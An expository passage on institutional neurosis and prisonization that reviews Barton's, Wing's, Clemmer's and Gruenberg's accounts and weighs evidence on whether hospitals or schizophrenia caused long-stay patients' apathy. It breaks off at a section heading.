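# Institutionalization syndrome and prisonization after long confinement

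## What institutional neurosis and prisonization mean

Institutional neurosis and prisonization are names for changes that psychiatrists and sociologists have reported in people who spend years in a mental hospital or a prison. Some stop making their own decisions, and some no longer want to leave when they get the chance. Written descriptions go back more than a century. The dispute is mostly over the cause, because most of the patients had a serious mental illness before they went in, and many of the prisoners had a troubled history.

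Chow and Priebe (2013), in *Understanding psychiatric institutionalization*, retell the case of one such patient, Samuel, who spent 36 years in a large mental hospital in Northern Ireland. The hospital kept him as an involuntary patient for the first 25 years. After that he refused discharge because he was happy with his life as it was. He went to church, did gardening and other odd jobs for fellow churchgoers, and used the hospital more or less as a lodging house. His years inside may have worn him down so much that he could no longer imagine another life, or he may have considered the alternatives and preferred to stay where he had a bed, some work and a congregation. The facts fit both readings, and much of the evidence on this subject is similarly ambiguous.

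The word "institutionalization" is ambiguous. Chow and Priebe reviewed 61 papers from eleven Western countries, published between 1961 and 2012, and found four meanings. Some writers mean the physical institution, with features such as locked doors, high walls and a site miles from town. Others mean the laws and policies that let a hospital hold or treat someone against their will, or a relationship in which staff take responsibility for patients and make decisions for them. Only the fourth meaning, the patient's own adaptation to institutional care, describes a change in the person, and it is the one that matters here. A patient who lives in an ordinary flat while a care team makes every decision can be institutionalized in the third sense without showing this change. Interest in the patient's adaptation was strongest in the 1960s, and only a small share of the later papers in the review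 discuss it.

### A loss of drive, and a culture learned inside

The psychiatrist Russell Barton introduced the term *institutional neurosis* in 1959, for apathy, lost initiative and submissiveness that Barton blamed on institutional life and not on the original illness. Tan (1979), in *Institutional Neurosis*, a study of a Malaysian hospital, reproduces a late and full version of Barton's list:

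- apathy, lack of initiative and loss of interest
- submissiveness
- lack of interest in the future
- a decline in personal habits and standards generally
- loss of individuality
- a resigned acceptance that things will go on as they are, indefinitely

Barton (1976), in *Institutional Neurosis*, adds that patients lose interest in things "not immediately personal or present", and that some show no resentment even at harsh or unfair orders. Some also develop a characteristic posture and gait. In an earlier edition, Barton (1966) used the name partly to persuade the public to treat the condition as a disease like other diseases, and not as a process that simply happens to people in hospitals. Although the name suggests that institutions cause the condition, Barton (1976) calls the cause uncertain and lists factors "associated with" it, such as idleness and bossy staff.

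John Wing, another psychiatrist, preferred the word *institutionalism*, meaning the harm done by a long hospital stay, especially a growing indifference to life outside. Wing (1962) drew the idea from *long-stay patients*, those who have been in hospital continuously for more than a set period, usually one or two years. In the two London hospitals he studied, patients who had been there longer had worse attitudes to discharge, but not worse symptoms. Wing (1970), in *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals*, treats "gradual acquiescence" in a life cut off from the outside community as central to the condition. His concept is narrower than Barton's, since a patient with institutionalism in Wing's sense might wash, work and talk on the ward as before but no longer care about anything outside the hospital.

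Wing and the sociologist George Brown later measured *clinical poverty* in patients, meaning blunted emotion, scant speech and social withdrawal. They also measured the *social poverty* of wards, meaning how little a ward offered in activity, possessions, freedom and contact with the outside.

The American sociologist Donald Clemmer coined the term *prisonization* in 1940 for a prisoner's gradual adoption of the customs, values and general culture of the prison. Clemmer (1950), in *Observations on Imprisonment as a Source of Criminality*, likens it to assimilation, in which newcomers come to share the sentiments and traditions of the group they join. The new prisoner gets a number in place of a name. Within a few months he calls the guards "screws" and the doctor "the croaker", wears his cap the way the others do and eats quickly. He comes to think that the prison ought to supply his needs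 and that he owes nothing in return, and he starts to want a quiet job while he serves out his time. Clemmer held that every prisoner goes through this much, but that only some go further and take on the gambling, the hatred of officers and the prisoners' code.

Barton and Wing described a loss of drive, initiative and interest, while Clemmer described something learned. A person can show one without the other. A prisoner who runs a card game, keeps up two feuds and knows which officer will ignore rule-breaking is thoroughly prisonized but has plenty of initiative. A patient who sits against a wall all day and speaks to nobody has lost a great deal of drive and interest but has picked up hardly any culture from the other patients.

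The two ideas overlap in places. Clemmer's prisoner who expects the prison to provide for him resembles a dependent patient. Chow and Priebe describe Gruenberg's "social breakdown syndrome", in which a patient loses ordinary social roles but also learns a new one, eventually accepting the part of a chronically sick person and identifying with the other sick people on the ward. Still, a study that finds prisoners picking up slang and hostility to officers does not show that they lose initiative, nor is apathy on a ward evidence that patients have taken on a culture.

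Later prison researchers mostly measured something broader, *prison adjustment*: how a prisoner copes with confinement, as judged by distress, reported problems, rule-breaking or attitudes.

### The resemblance to schizophrenia

Most of the argument about hospitals arises because many long-stay patients had schizophrenia, which can by itself produce much of what Barton described.

Schizophrenia is a severe mental illness whose most conspicuous symptoms are delusions and hallucinations. Psychiatrists call these positive symptoms, because they add something to ordinary experience. *Negative symptoms* are losses. Mosolov and Yaltonskaya (2022), in *Primary and Secondary Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia*, give the five on which researchers have settled: avolition (lack of energy and initiative, loss of interest in usual activities), anhedonia (inability to feel pleasure), social withdrawal,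 alogia (little speech, with little in it) and blunted emotion. Set beside Barton's features, they look like this:

| Barton's feature | Nearest match in schizophrenia |
|---|---|
| Apathy, lack of initiative | Avolition, almost word for word |
| Loss of interest | Avolition, and to some degree anhedonia |
| Decline in personal habits | Poor grooming and hygiene, which a standard rating scale counts under avolition |
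| No resentment at unfair orders | Blunted emotion |
| Lack of interest in the future | Partial: patients may enjoy the moment without being able to look forward |
| Submissiveness, loss of individuality, resignation | No close match |
| Posture and gait | No close match, though antipsychotic drugs can cause stiffness |

The core of the list is close to a description of avolition. The remaining features are mainly submission and resignation, which were among the features Tan found most often. Tan rated 100 randomly chosen patients on the long-stay wards of Hospital Bahagia, 73 of whom had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Tan found that 96 were resigned to things going on as before, 93 had lost their individuality and 91 were submissive, while 63 were apathetic and 31 had let their personal habits go. The gap is weak evidence that the hospital changed these patients, because nearly everyone will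 look submissive on a crowded ward where staff expect obedience, whether or not they have changed. Tan also found 31 patients who did not know their own names, which ward routine is unlikely to explain, and conceded that with so many schizophrenic patients in the sample it was difficult to show that institutional neurosis was a separate disorder.

The illness can have these effects without a long hospital stay. Mosolov and Yaltonskaya cite estimates that between 11% and 37% of patients have persistent negative symptoms after their first psychotic episode, before most of them could have spent years on a ward. But they also note that psychiatrists separate primary negative symptoms, which belong to the illness itself, from secondary ones, which have other causes, such as depression, drug side effects or withdrawal out of fear of persecutors. In one study of 1,452 patients, 57.6% had at least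 one negative symptom, but only 12.9% had primary ones. Both their review and the European Psychiatric Association's *EPA guidance on assessment of negative symptoms in schizophrenia* list social deprivation during long hospital stays as a cause of secondary symptoms, although Mosolov and Yaltonskaya think it is a less frequent one.

Psychiatrists today therefore accept that an institution can produce something like Barton's syndrome. Mosolov and Yaltonskaya say it is often impossible to establish definitely whether it did so in a given patient. They advise taking a detailed history and watching what happens to the symptoms when the patient moves house or changes occupation.

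### Six explanations

There are at least six possible explanations for why a long-stay patient is apathetic or unwilling: the institution, the illness, sedating drugs, ageing, sensible adaptation, and selection. Several can be true at once.

The subject takes its name from the explanation that blames the institution. Some support for this explanation comes from places where schizophrenia was not the reason for admission. *The Case of the Neurasthenic* (1919), published in the British periodical *The Hospital*, complained that tuberculosis patients in sanatoria, with every detail arranged for them, lost their taste for work and became loungers. This is weak evidence, because it is an opinion piece with no counts and tuberculosis is itself exhausting. Tan's figures are open to more than one interpretation. Patients with severe institutional neurosis differed from the rest in how many ward activities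 they took part in, which could be because idleness causes apathy or because apathetic patients don't volunteer. Severity had no relation to length of stay among patients who had stayed from 2 to 37 years. That counts against slow, cumulative damage, but not against damage done in the first two years. In writing on prisons, the *deprivation explanation* is the view that prisoners' attitudes and conduct are responses to what prison takes away.

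If the illness is responsible, the same person would have declined in much the same way at home. This rival explanation is the hardest to rule out, and it predicts that patients will stay apathetic when their surroundings improve.

Sedating drugs could make a patient slow, stiff and indifferent even without the effects of illness or ward routine, and Barton counted drugs among the factors associated with institutional neurosis. *The longitudinal effect of clozapine-associated sedation on motivation in schizophrenia*, a study of a strongly sedating antipsychotic, describes the existing evidence linking sedation to secondary negative symptoms as weak and anecdotal. In Tan's sample, only 33 patients were taking antipsychotics, so at least 30 of the 63 apathetic patients were not, though they may have taken them earlier or been on other sedatives.

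The effects of a long hospital stay are hard to separate from those of ageing, because patients grow older during it. Chow and Priebe cite a comparison of inpatients and outpatients with schizophrenia that found no difference in cognitive deficits after adjusting for age and length of illness. Age may also add to any effects of institutional life. *Aging of severely mentally ill patients*, a Swedish study, compared people first admitted before and after the country reorganized its psychiatric care. Staff rated the earlier group as functioning worse, and the study suggests that old age and many years in institutions had together caused this.

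Passivity may be a sensible adaptation, with nothing in the person damaged. Where speaking up achieves nothing, people stop doing it. Walker, Yates and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of life, wellbeing, recovery, and progress*, interviewed 37 older patients and 48 staff of England's forensic mental health services, which treat people who have offended. A physiotherapist described doctors overruling patients until the patients wondered "what's the point of me having a voice". A nurse described patients who deliberately stopped taking their medication to fall ill and get back to a ward they knew. Arranging a relapse in order to return is pursuing a goal, which is unlike apathy. If adaptation is the right explanation, passivity should lift fairly quickly once initiative gets results, whereas a loss of capacity should persist.

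*Selection* is the possibility that, even before admission, the people who stayed differed from those who left. Differences in schooling, which came before hospitalization, may be a sign of this in Tan's data. Of the 79 patients who had never been to school, 51 were severe cases, compared with 8 of the 21 who had. The prison literature has a related idea, the *importation explanation*, which holds that prisoners bring their attitudes and conduct from outside.

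Selection alone can raise the average apathy of the patients who remain in a hospital. In an invented example, a hospital admits 100 people whose apathy scores never change. Eighty are mildly ill and score 2 out of 10, and twenty are severely ill and score 8. Each year the hospital discharges half of the remaining mildly ill patients and none of the severely ill.

| Years since admission | Mildly ill, still inside | Severely ill, still inside | Average apathy score |
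|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 6.8 |

Suppose a hospital admits a similar hundred patients every year and the less apathetic ones tend to leave sooner. A researcher who visits on a single day could find average apathy more than twice as high among four-year patients as among new arrivals, which would look like gradual damage by the hospital even if it had harmed no one. Real discharge rates were uneven enough to make this a serious concern. *Post-Hospital Adjustment of Chronic Mental Patients* (Brown, Carstairs and Topping, 1958) reported that, until shortly before it was written, a patient's chances of discharge were already low after two years and fell to about 1 in 100 by the eleventh. Patients still in hospital by then were those who remained after a decade of selection. Selection can affect attitudes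 in the same way. If patients who badly want to leave tend to get out, contented patients will make up a larger share of the long-stayers without anyone having changed their mind.

A survey taken at one time can show that people with longer stays are worse off, but not whether they got worse inside or were already worse off when they arrived. Following the same people over time can show that they changed, but not whether the institution, the illness or the passage of time caused it. An experiment that changes the surroundings of some randomly chosen people but not others can show that the surroundings made the difference, at least for the change it tested and the period it lasted.

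## How early observers explained the changes

The earliest explanations came from ward doctors, prison employees and a few outsiders who arranged to be locked up, all of whom inferred causes from what they saw every day. Denis Martin, a British psychiatrist, gave one of the first modern accounts in a 1955 *Lancet* paper, "Institutionalisation". He described patients who had stopped questioning whether they belonged in hospital and had surrendered more or less completely to its routine. Barton's book, published four years later, listed causes that ward staff could do something about.

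### Barton's eight causes and their remedies

Barton associated institutional neurosis with eight factors in a patient's surroundings. The treatment chapter of Barton's book is subtitled "Correction of the Various Factors", and each remedy more or less reverses one of them. Tan looked for the same eight factors in Malaysia and explains how most of them could contribute to the condition.

| Cause | How it could act | Remedy |
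|---|---|---|
| Loss of contact with the outside world | Visits dry up and the ward becomes the only world the patient knows | Re-establish contact |
| Enforced idleness | Abilities go unused and the day has no purpose | A daily round of useful work, recreation and social events |
| Brutality, browbeating and teasing | Fear teaches the patient to give in | Stamp it out |
| Bossiness of staff | Staff decide everything, so initiative achieves nothing | Change staff attitudes |
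| Loss of friends, possessions and personal events | Isolation breeds apathy, which isolates the patient further | Let patients have friends, belongings and occasions of their own |
| Drugs | Sedation dulls the patient | Reduce them where possible |
| Ward atmosphere | Drab surroundings suggest that nothing matters | A homelier, friendlier ward |
| Loss of prospects outside | With no home or job in view, the patient loses confidence and fears leaving | Show the patient real prospects of housing, work and friends |

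Barton seems to have added brutality to his list of causes late. The contents page of his second edition has headings for only the other seven. Before the 1976 edition appeared, inquiries at the Farleigh, Whittingham and South Ockendon hospitals had, in Tan's view, established beyond reasonable doubt that brutality occurred. These inquiries may well have prompted the change.

Several of the causes could come from the way a large ward runs, without anyone intending harm. Tan describes a small, poorly trained staff looking after many patients, a few of whom are dangerous. Restrictions meant for those few spread to the harmless majority, and the ward then runs smoothly only if everyone submits. A patient who waits to be told when to wash is less trouble than one who wants to go into town, and a nurse with a full ward is likely to treat the two differently.

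Some of these conditions were extreme at Hospital Bahagia. Its long-stay wards held more than 1,000 patients, but their occupational therapy unit could take about 20. Of Tan's 100 patients, 21 had a visitor during their first six months in the hospital, but only four had one in the six months before the study.

Whether the conditions caused the apathy is much less clear. Tan found no significant link between reported abuse and the severity of institutional neurosis. Women with fewer possessions were more severely affected, but withdrawn patients may be worse at getting and keeping things. When Tan asked about bossy staff, roughly half of the patients denied that there were too many rules and the rest gave no answer. Tan suggested that the denials might reflect submissiveness. That could be right, but if both complaints and their absence count as evidence of bossy staff, no answer could have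 counted against Barton's theory.

The success of the remedies doesn't establish what caused the apathy either. Work and company might help a patient whose apathy came entirely from schizophrenia rather than from idleness and isolation. Similarly, glasses correct short sight, though a lack of glasses doesn't cause it. And if a hospital corrects all eight factors together, as Barton would have wanted, its staff cannot tell which of them mattered.

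Barton did not think that institutions were the only cause. *Institutional neurosis* (Jha, 1972), by the deputy superintendent of a mental hospital in Ranchi, India, repeats this caution. On this account, the disorder is called "institutional" only because people first generally recognized it in institutions. Many people in institutions never develop it, while hermits, some housewives and old age pensioners probably have similar symptoms although they live alone. Extending the theory to idle and isolated lives anywhere makes it more plausible, but also makes the hospital's own contribution harder to identify. If pensioners living alone can become apathetic in this way, a ward of elderly people without visitors might contain some cases however well the staff behaved.

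### Gruenberg's seven steps

Barton's causes all operate at once and in no particular order. Gruenberg (1974), in *The Social Breakdown Syndrome and Its Prevention*, proposed a sequence, and it begins well before the hospital. A committee of the American Public Health Association had named the syndrome in 1962. The committee meant a pattern of withdrawal, of anger and hostility, or of both, which it saw in many different mental disorders. A patient who smashes windows can therefore have social breakdown syndrome, although nobody would call that patient apathetic. In Gruenberg's account the chronic form develops like this:

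1. **The push.** A man cannot do what others expect of him. Usually this passes, because he improves, gets away, or finds an excuse that everyone accepts.
2. **Heightened suggestibility.** The gap persists and he accepts the blame for it. He begins to doubt himself and relies more on the people around him for cues about right and wrong. His attempts to put things right frighten or annoy them, which makes him more desperate, until he either explodes or withdraws.
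3. **Labeling.** People call him crazy, and he gets a vague diagnosis and a recommendation that he go to hospital.
4. **Extrusion.** He enters hospital. Gruenberg thought formal commitment the most damaging route, because the man's own family joins in the petition against him.
5. **Institutionalization.** The old-fashioned hospital expects nothing of him except obedience. Nobody blames him for his failures any more, but his own impulses and opinions no longer have any bearing on what happens during the day.
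6. **Compliance and isolation.** He follows the rules to stay out of trouble, while still thinking himself different from the other patients. Visiting hours are short and he loses touch with his family.
7. **Identification.** He comes to identify with the other patients, anticipates what staff want and becomes a "good patient", or else takes up one of the rebellious roles for which the hospital is equally prepared. His ability to work and to deal with people in ordinary ways becomes awkward from disuse.

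Gruenberg estimated that about two-thirds of episodes start outside the hospital. A 1963 survey of Dutchess County, New York, found 139 people with the syndrome, 40 of whom were living outside hospital. So in this theory, the hospital mostly prolongs breakdowns that began elsewhere.

Gruenberg illustrated the early steps with a laboratory scientist who lost his job in a mass layoff. After six months without work, he joined a training course for salesmen, a job he thought beneath him but could not afford to refuse. On the first day he called the instructor a liar and a thief. After being sent home, he threatened to throw his eldest child out of a window. His belligerence disappeared almost as soon as he reached the mental hospital, and he was home within weeks. Gruenberg thought the man improved because the staff relieved him of an impossible demand by treating his behavior as an illness,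 and made it plain that they expected him to recover and that his family could visit at any time. In 1930, Gruenberg thought, the same man would have faced police, a magistrate and a commitment petition, and then entered a hospital where days might pass before a psychiatrist took his history.

The case fits the theory, but Gruenberg chose it because the records happened to contain the relevant facts, which they seldom did. In a recent run of consecutive cases, the syndrome stopped within two weeks of treatment for more than half of the patients, but only a few could tell what the conflict between demand and performance had been. Gruenberg replied that such conflicts are rarely conspicuous and that clinicians do not look for them. He may be right, but there is still little direct evidence for the first step, on which the others depend. Gruenberg said only that the whole sequence could be postulated,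 and it seems to have been reconstructed backward from the patients on the chronic wards.

The method for finding cases was more careful than the theory. *Identifying Cases of the Social Breakdown Syndrome*, by Gruenberg, Brandon and Kasius, describes early interviews in which randomly chosen hospital staff were asked about randomly chosen patients on their wards. Staff had to describe what the patient had done in the past few days. This avoids a weakness of ordinary clinical memory, since a doctor thinking of long-stay patients in general may remember the most striking cases, such as a man who has not spoken for ten years, and forget the many patients who make their own beds.

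### Clemmer's prison

Clemmer could get closer to prisoners than most researchers. Haynes (1949), in *The Sociological Study of the Prison Community*, reports that Clemmer worked in the Illinois prison system for nine years and based *The Prison Community* on Menard, a prison with about 2,300 men and 230 employees, between 1931 and 1934. Clemmer sat on the board that classified prisoners, but he also coached football teams, helped prisoners who wrote for publication and listened to people's troubles.

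His paper on prison leaders, first published in 1938 and translated as *El fenómeno del liderazgo en la comunidad de la prisión* (2021), explains where his information came from. He asked 60 prisoners a set of questions about their social ties and took life histories from men he knew belonged to informal groups. He also used the files that a psychiatrist, a psychologist, a physician and a sociologist compiled on every prisoner, and three years of his own observation. He had no disciplinary duties, which he thought helped him win trust. He thought what the 60 men told him about leadership was too subjective to quantify.

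Clemmer drew from this work what he called the "universal factors of prisonization", which affect every prisoner. They include accepting an inferior role, learning how the prison is organized, using prison slang, eating hurriedly, feeling that one owes nothing, wanting a quiet job, and forming new habits of dressing, working and sleeping. Most of these are unremarkable. Wearing issued clothes, for example, is hardly a change of personality, and a new army recruit goes through nearly all of these changes in a month.

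Clemmer wrote that after many years in prison, the universal factors alone would probably disrupt a man's personality so much that he could hardly be happy in any community. He thought men who served a year or so and absorbed only these factors could start again without much difficulty. His claim about long sentences is the part of his theory closest to institutional neurosis, and he offered it as a judgment from experience, with no figures.

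The remaining changes, including the hostility and the loyalty to other prisoners, depend on the man and his circumstances. Clemmer described two extremes:

| Condition | Least prisonized | Most prisonized |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Short | Many years |
| Personality before prison | Fairly stable | Somewhat unstable, but capable of strong convictions and loyalty |
| Ties outside | Good relationships continue | Few good relationships |
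| Prison groups | Gets along with others but joins no close group | Ready and able to join one |
| Prisoners' code | Does not accept it blindly, and sometimes helps officials | Accepts it almost blindly |
| Cellmate and workmates | Men who are not leaders and not fully part of the culture | Men with the same leanings as himself |
| Pastimes | Serious work and recreation | Gambling, and sex that Clemmer considered abnormal |

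Not all of these conditions are causes. Accepting the code is much of what prisonization means, so it cannot also explain why someone became prisonized. A man brings his personality and outside ties with him to prison, a point later emphasized in the importation explanation. Sentence length is ambiguous as a cause, because courts tend to give the longest sentences to men with the worst records.

Clemmer thought that prisoners were assigned to cellmates and work gangs largely by chance. If so, all sorts of newcomers would have been placed with strongly prisonized cellmates, and comparing them with other newcomers could in principle have separated the influence of fellow prisoners from the newcomer's own character. Clemmer listed chance placement as an influence but did not make this comparison.

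Clemmer's picture of the culture that newcomers absorb also contains some tension. Sobecki (2020), in *Donald Clemmer's Concept of Prisonisation*, notes that Clemmer compared prisonization to the "Americanization" of immigrants. But Clemmer also described the prisoners' world as confused, with no settled structure or common goals, and with nearly as much conflict among prisoners as between prisoners and officials. In the leadership study, about 60% of new arrivals eventually joined a close group. The groups had no real aim beyond passing the time comfortably, and most leaders lost their position within about a year. Assimilation into such a world must be looser than the comparison with immigrants suggests.

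Observers elsewhere did find a recognizable prisoners' code. Haynes describes how Hans Riemer volunteered to serve three months in the Kansas State Penitentiary in 1936, under a real conviction and commitment. Neither the officials nor the prisoners knew why he was there. Riemer found that prisoners admired "right guys", men who stayed loyal to other convicts and did not take advantage of them. At Menard, too, a leader had to be "right". Reports from two observers in different states are decent evidence that the code existed, but much weaker evidence that it changed people permanently, because a prisoner who wants to avoid trouble will follow the code whether or not he believes in it.

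Clemmer's book is still valued as a description of prison life. The reissue, *The Prison Community* (Clemmer, Wildeman and Wakefield, 2025), presents it as a landmark and an early attempt at serious study of a prison's culture, social life and administration. The publisher's summary emphasizes how prisoners form a community and how the administration constrains them. Sobecki observes that Polish writers have usually limited prisonization to adopting the prisoners' subculture. Clemmer defined prison culture more broadly to include the official rules and daily routine, so a man who ignored every other prisoner but lived by the timetable would still count as somewhat prisonized.

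### Disuse, reward, lost roles and learning

Barton, Gruenberg and Clemmer tend to mix several mechanisms together, though these lead to different expectations.

*Disuse of skills* means that people get worse at what they stop doing. Someone who has not cooked, handled money or caught a bus for fifteen years will be bad at all three. If disuse is the main mechanism, decline should be gradual, and practice should reverse at least some of it. Gradual decline is hard to reconcile with Tan's data, in which severity did not rise with length of stay.

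*Reward for passivity* would explain the patient's behavior as a sensible adaptation. The man at Gruenberg's sixth step obeys to keep out of trouble, and he still considers himself different from the others. To a doctor walking through the ward, he would look much like a man who could no longer decide anything. Even after staff began to respond to initiative, he might sensibly stay passive for some weeks to see whether the new policy lasted.

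The sociologist Erving Goffman was concerned with the loss of outside roles. Chow and Priebe recount that he did fieldwork in 1955–56 in a federal mental hospital in Washington with more than 7,000 inmates. He called such places "total institutions", closed off from society and run to a schedule imposed from above, and argued that they strip people of their past roles until only the role of inmate remains. *Chronic Patients and Institutions* (1981) distinguishes the suspension of other roles, which happens to any hospital patient, from the chronic patient's complete loss of them. If so, discharge alone would do little good for a chronic patient, such as a former bus driver who can still drive but has no job or family to return to.

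Only Clemmer made learning from other inmates central to his explanation. He thought even dependence came partly from this, because over weeks or months of mixing with the others, prisoners picked up the opinion that they could expect to be provided for. Barton attributed patients' dependence to staff deciding everything for them.

Barton and Clemmer disagree about the effects of social ties. Clemmer's least prisonized man joins no close group, while Barton counts the loss of friends among the causes of institutional neurosis. Both could be right, since they were explaining different outcomes. A prisoner who avoids everyone for ten years might never adopt the prisoners' code but still become thoroughly apathetic. Gruenberg combined the two ideas, making isolation from family the sixth step in his account and attachment to fellow patients the seventh.

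### What an observer inside can know

People who spend years in an institution can notice many things a questionnaire would miss, such as that visits stop, that staff choose a patient's clothes, or that prisoners punish informers. They can also refute a sweeping claim, as Barton did by pointing out that many people in institutions never develop the neurosis. But they cannot easily tell what the people they observed would have been like elsewhere.

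Ward doctors saw apathetic patients with schizophrenia but did not see equally ill people who had stayed at home, so they could not tell how much of the apathy the ward had caused. Gruenberg's surveys came closest to providing this comparison because they counted cases both inside and outside the hospital.

Most observers also had no measurements from before admission. Tan wrote that the symptoms of long-stay patients differed from those on admission, but the study's interviews took place only after patients had been inside for years. Clemmer did better, since he studied men at various stages of their sentences. Yet Linda Minke, in Prison Service Journal's *Perrie Lectures 2013* issue (2014), points out that he focused mainly on how men enter prison culture and paid little attention to what happens as release approaches. His account cannot show whether the changes last, and later researchers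 had to test that with questionnaires.

The voluntary prisoners were unusual because they knew what they had been like before prison. Thomas Mott Osborne, a prison reformer, spent a week in New York's Auburn Prison in 1913 under the name Tom Brown, after telling the prisoners what he was doing. Critics objected that a volunteer could not see prison as a sentenced man does, and Haynes reports that Osborne agreed. Riemer was far better disguised, but he too knew that he had gone in by choice, and his three months inside were too short to show the effects of ten years.

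Many observers wanted reform. In a memoir on the website Psychoanalysis and Psychotherapy, the psychiatrist David Clark recalls feeling guilty whenever he left a prestigious London hospital and saw the hundreds of neglected patients in ordinary mental hospitals. Wanting to help them was one of his reasons for taking charge at Fulbourn, near Cambridge. Reformers like Clark had good reason to be angry, and they may have noticed harm that complacent colleagues had stopped seeing. But reformers naturally look for causes that reform can remove. Barton's eight causes do not include schizophrenia, and all of them are things a hospital could at least try to change.

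By 1950 Clemmer was running the prisons of the District of Columbia, and he wrote that imprisonment, even in progressive institutions, often increases prisoners' criminality. This carries some weight, since the head of a prison system has little to gain from saying it. As evidence, he cited the 40 to 80 percent of American prisoners who returned to prison for new offenses. But he conceded that most people arrive with some criminality already, that life after release may bring it out again, and that "no scientific evidence" showed exactly how, or how much, prison culture shapes prisoners.

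## Surveys of long-stay patients: hospital or illness?

The ward doctors had no comparison group. From about 1960 researchers began to compare groups of patients, and whether the hospital or the illness seemed to be the cause depended on which groups they compared. Patients in bleak hospitals were in a worse state than patients in better ones, which suggests that hospital conditions did harm. But patients who had left years earlier had much the same symptoms as those who had stayed, as would be expected if the illness were the cause.

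### Three hospitals in 1960

In 1960 Wing and Brown surveyed women with schizophrenia on the long-stay wards of three English mental hospitals, in samples of 100, 73 and 100. They published the results the next year as *Social Treatment of Chronic Schizophrenia*. The hospitals treated people with the same diagnosis in quite different conditions, so if conditions matter, the women in the worst hospital should have been in the worst state. To test this, Wing and Brown had to measure ward conditions separately from the women's state, which they only partly managed to do.

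| Measure | Source of information | How the woman's own illness could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ward restrictiveness | Staff, on the ward's rules and routines | Staff may make stricter rules for more disturbed patients |
| Use of time | An account of how each woman spent her day | A woman with no drive may do nothing even when there is something to do |
| Possessions | A list of ordinary belongings | A withdrawn woman may lose things, or never ask for them |
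| Speech | A psychiatric interview | Directly: scant speech is a symptom |
| Withdrawal | Nurses' ratings of her behavior on the ward | Directly, though nurses in different hospitals may have different standards |

In the best of the three hospitals 6% of the women were mute, compared with 24% in the worst. The average score for social withdrawal was 2.9 in the best and 5.4 in the worst, and the time a woman spent doing nothing was under three hours a day in the best and more than five and a half in the worst. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of a few percentage points in muteness, but it is unlikely to produce one of 18. Muteness is also the hardest of these measures to misjudge, because two nurses who may disagree about whether a woman is withdrawn will usually agree about whether she speaks.

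Older women, and women who had stayed longer, might be quieter in any hospital. Wing and Brown therefore allowed for age and length of stay, and the differences between the hospitals remained.

Selection is harder to deal with. Wing and Brown checked for it, and its most obvious form would have worked against their result. Suppose two hospitals each admit 100 women, 10 of them mute, and neither hospital affects anyone's speech. The liberal hospital discharges 60 of the women who talk, and the strict one discharges 20. Mute women then make up 10 of the 40 left in the liberal hospital (25%) and 10 of the 80 left in the strict one (about 13%). So if the better hospitals also discharged their milder patients sooner, they should have ended up with a larger share of mute women, but Wing and Brown found the reverse. For selection to explain their figures, the worst hospital must have admitted sicker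 women to begin with, or the best one must have sent its sickest women elsewhere.

The patients could also have shaped the wards. A nurse in charge of many silent, withdrawn women has more reason to decide for them what they will do. Time spent doing nothing is especially hard to interpret, because Wing and Brown counted it as part of a ward's social poverty, while a psychiatrist could count the same five hours in a chair as avolition. This objection is stronger for differences between two wards of one hospital than for differences between hospitals, because managers mostly decide whether a hospital has a workshop or lets women keep their own clothes.

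Another weakness is that the 273 women lived in only three hospitals. The worst hospital may also have differed from the best in its drugs, catchment area or quality of doctors, and adding more women from the same three hospitals would not have helped to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of bare wards. Still, the survey is good evidence that clinical and social poverty occurred together in 1960, and moderately good evidence that social poverty contributed to clinical poverty. Wing and Brown returned to all three hospitals over the next eight years to see whether the women changed when the wards did.

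### Length of stay and the wish to leave

If wards harmed patients gradually, those who had stayed longer should have been worse off. In a 1962 survey, Wing looked for this pattern in random samples of men with schizophrenia from two London hospitals, all under sixty and resident for at least two years. He rated their symptoms, their behavior on the ward and their attitudes to discharge. Men who had stayed longer had less favorable attitudes to discharge, even after he allowed for age and type of symptoms. Symptoms and ward behavior showed no such trend, except for a single item of behavior, which may well have been due to chance because he tested many items.

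This seems at first to conflict with the survey of the three hospitals. If a bare ward makes people mute and withdrawn, men with twenty years on the ward should have been more withdrawn than men with three, but they were not. One possibility is that patients become as withdrawn as the ward will make them within a year or two and then stay that way, so that their condition depends heavily on the state of the ward but hardly at all on the length of their stay. Wing could not rule this out because he had excluded everyone in their first two years. The other possibility is that the symptoms came from the illness, which had done most of its damage early.

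Wing's concept of institutionalism rests on the trend in attitudes, but selective discharge could produce at least some of that trend. Suppose half of the men want to leave after two years inside, and nobody changes his mind. Each year the hospital discharges one man in twenty, all from those who want to leave. Nine years later, only about a fifth of the remaining men want to leave. But this requires doctors to discharge men according to their wishes, regardless of how ill they are. It seems more likely that doctors mainly discharged the healthier men, but then the men who had been inside longer should have had worse symptoms, and they did not. Selective discharge is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

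Abrahamson (2015), in *Deinstitutionalization*, rejects Wing and Brown's view that patients gradually lose interest in the outside world. He ran a rehabilitation team at Goodmayes Hospital, east of London, from the early 1970s. In his surveys, patients were reluctant to leave because they knew little about the alternatives and worried about coping. Abrahamson (2023), in *Broken Promises in Long-term Psychiatric Care*, reports that nearly half of the patients thought they would be homeless unless they could return to their family or rent somewhere, and a third thought they would need a job to have any money. Both beliefs were accurate for England in the 1970s. He criticizes most surveys of attitudes to discharge for relying on a few brief questions, and reports that even patients who were mute or whose speech was severely incoherent could indicate what they wanted for the future.

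Abrahamson and his colleagues asked long-stay patients at Goodmayes whom they knew. Patients named ten or twelve people on average, with a range from four or fewer to 25 or more, and counted about a third of them as friends. Nurses made up about a third of these contacts and relatives about a tenth. Apart from relatives, almost everyone the patients knew outside the hospital was a former patient or former member of staff, so discharge meant leaving nearly everyone they knew. About a quarter of the contacts lived on other wards. These were more likely than contacts on the patient's own ward to be friends whom the patient trusted, and a nurse rating withdrawal on one ward could easily miss them.

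This makes many refusals look sensible, but it does not rule out institutionalism. Someone who has lived on a ward for twenty years may worry about coping because the ward never let them cook or handle money, and may know nobody outside because the visits stopped. Wing and Abrahamson disagree about whether such patients have stopped caring about life outside or have made a reasonable guess about what it would be like for them. If they have made a reasonable guess, information and practice should change their minds fairly easily. In Abrahamson's experience, offering choice and preparation worked better than pressing people to move, which fits his view. However, he ran the service he was reporting on, and the team chose people for its preparation houses mainly because they were interested in leaving.

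### Patients who had left

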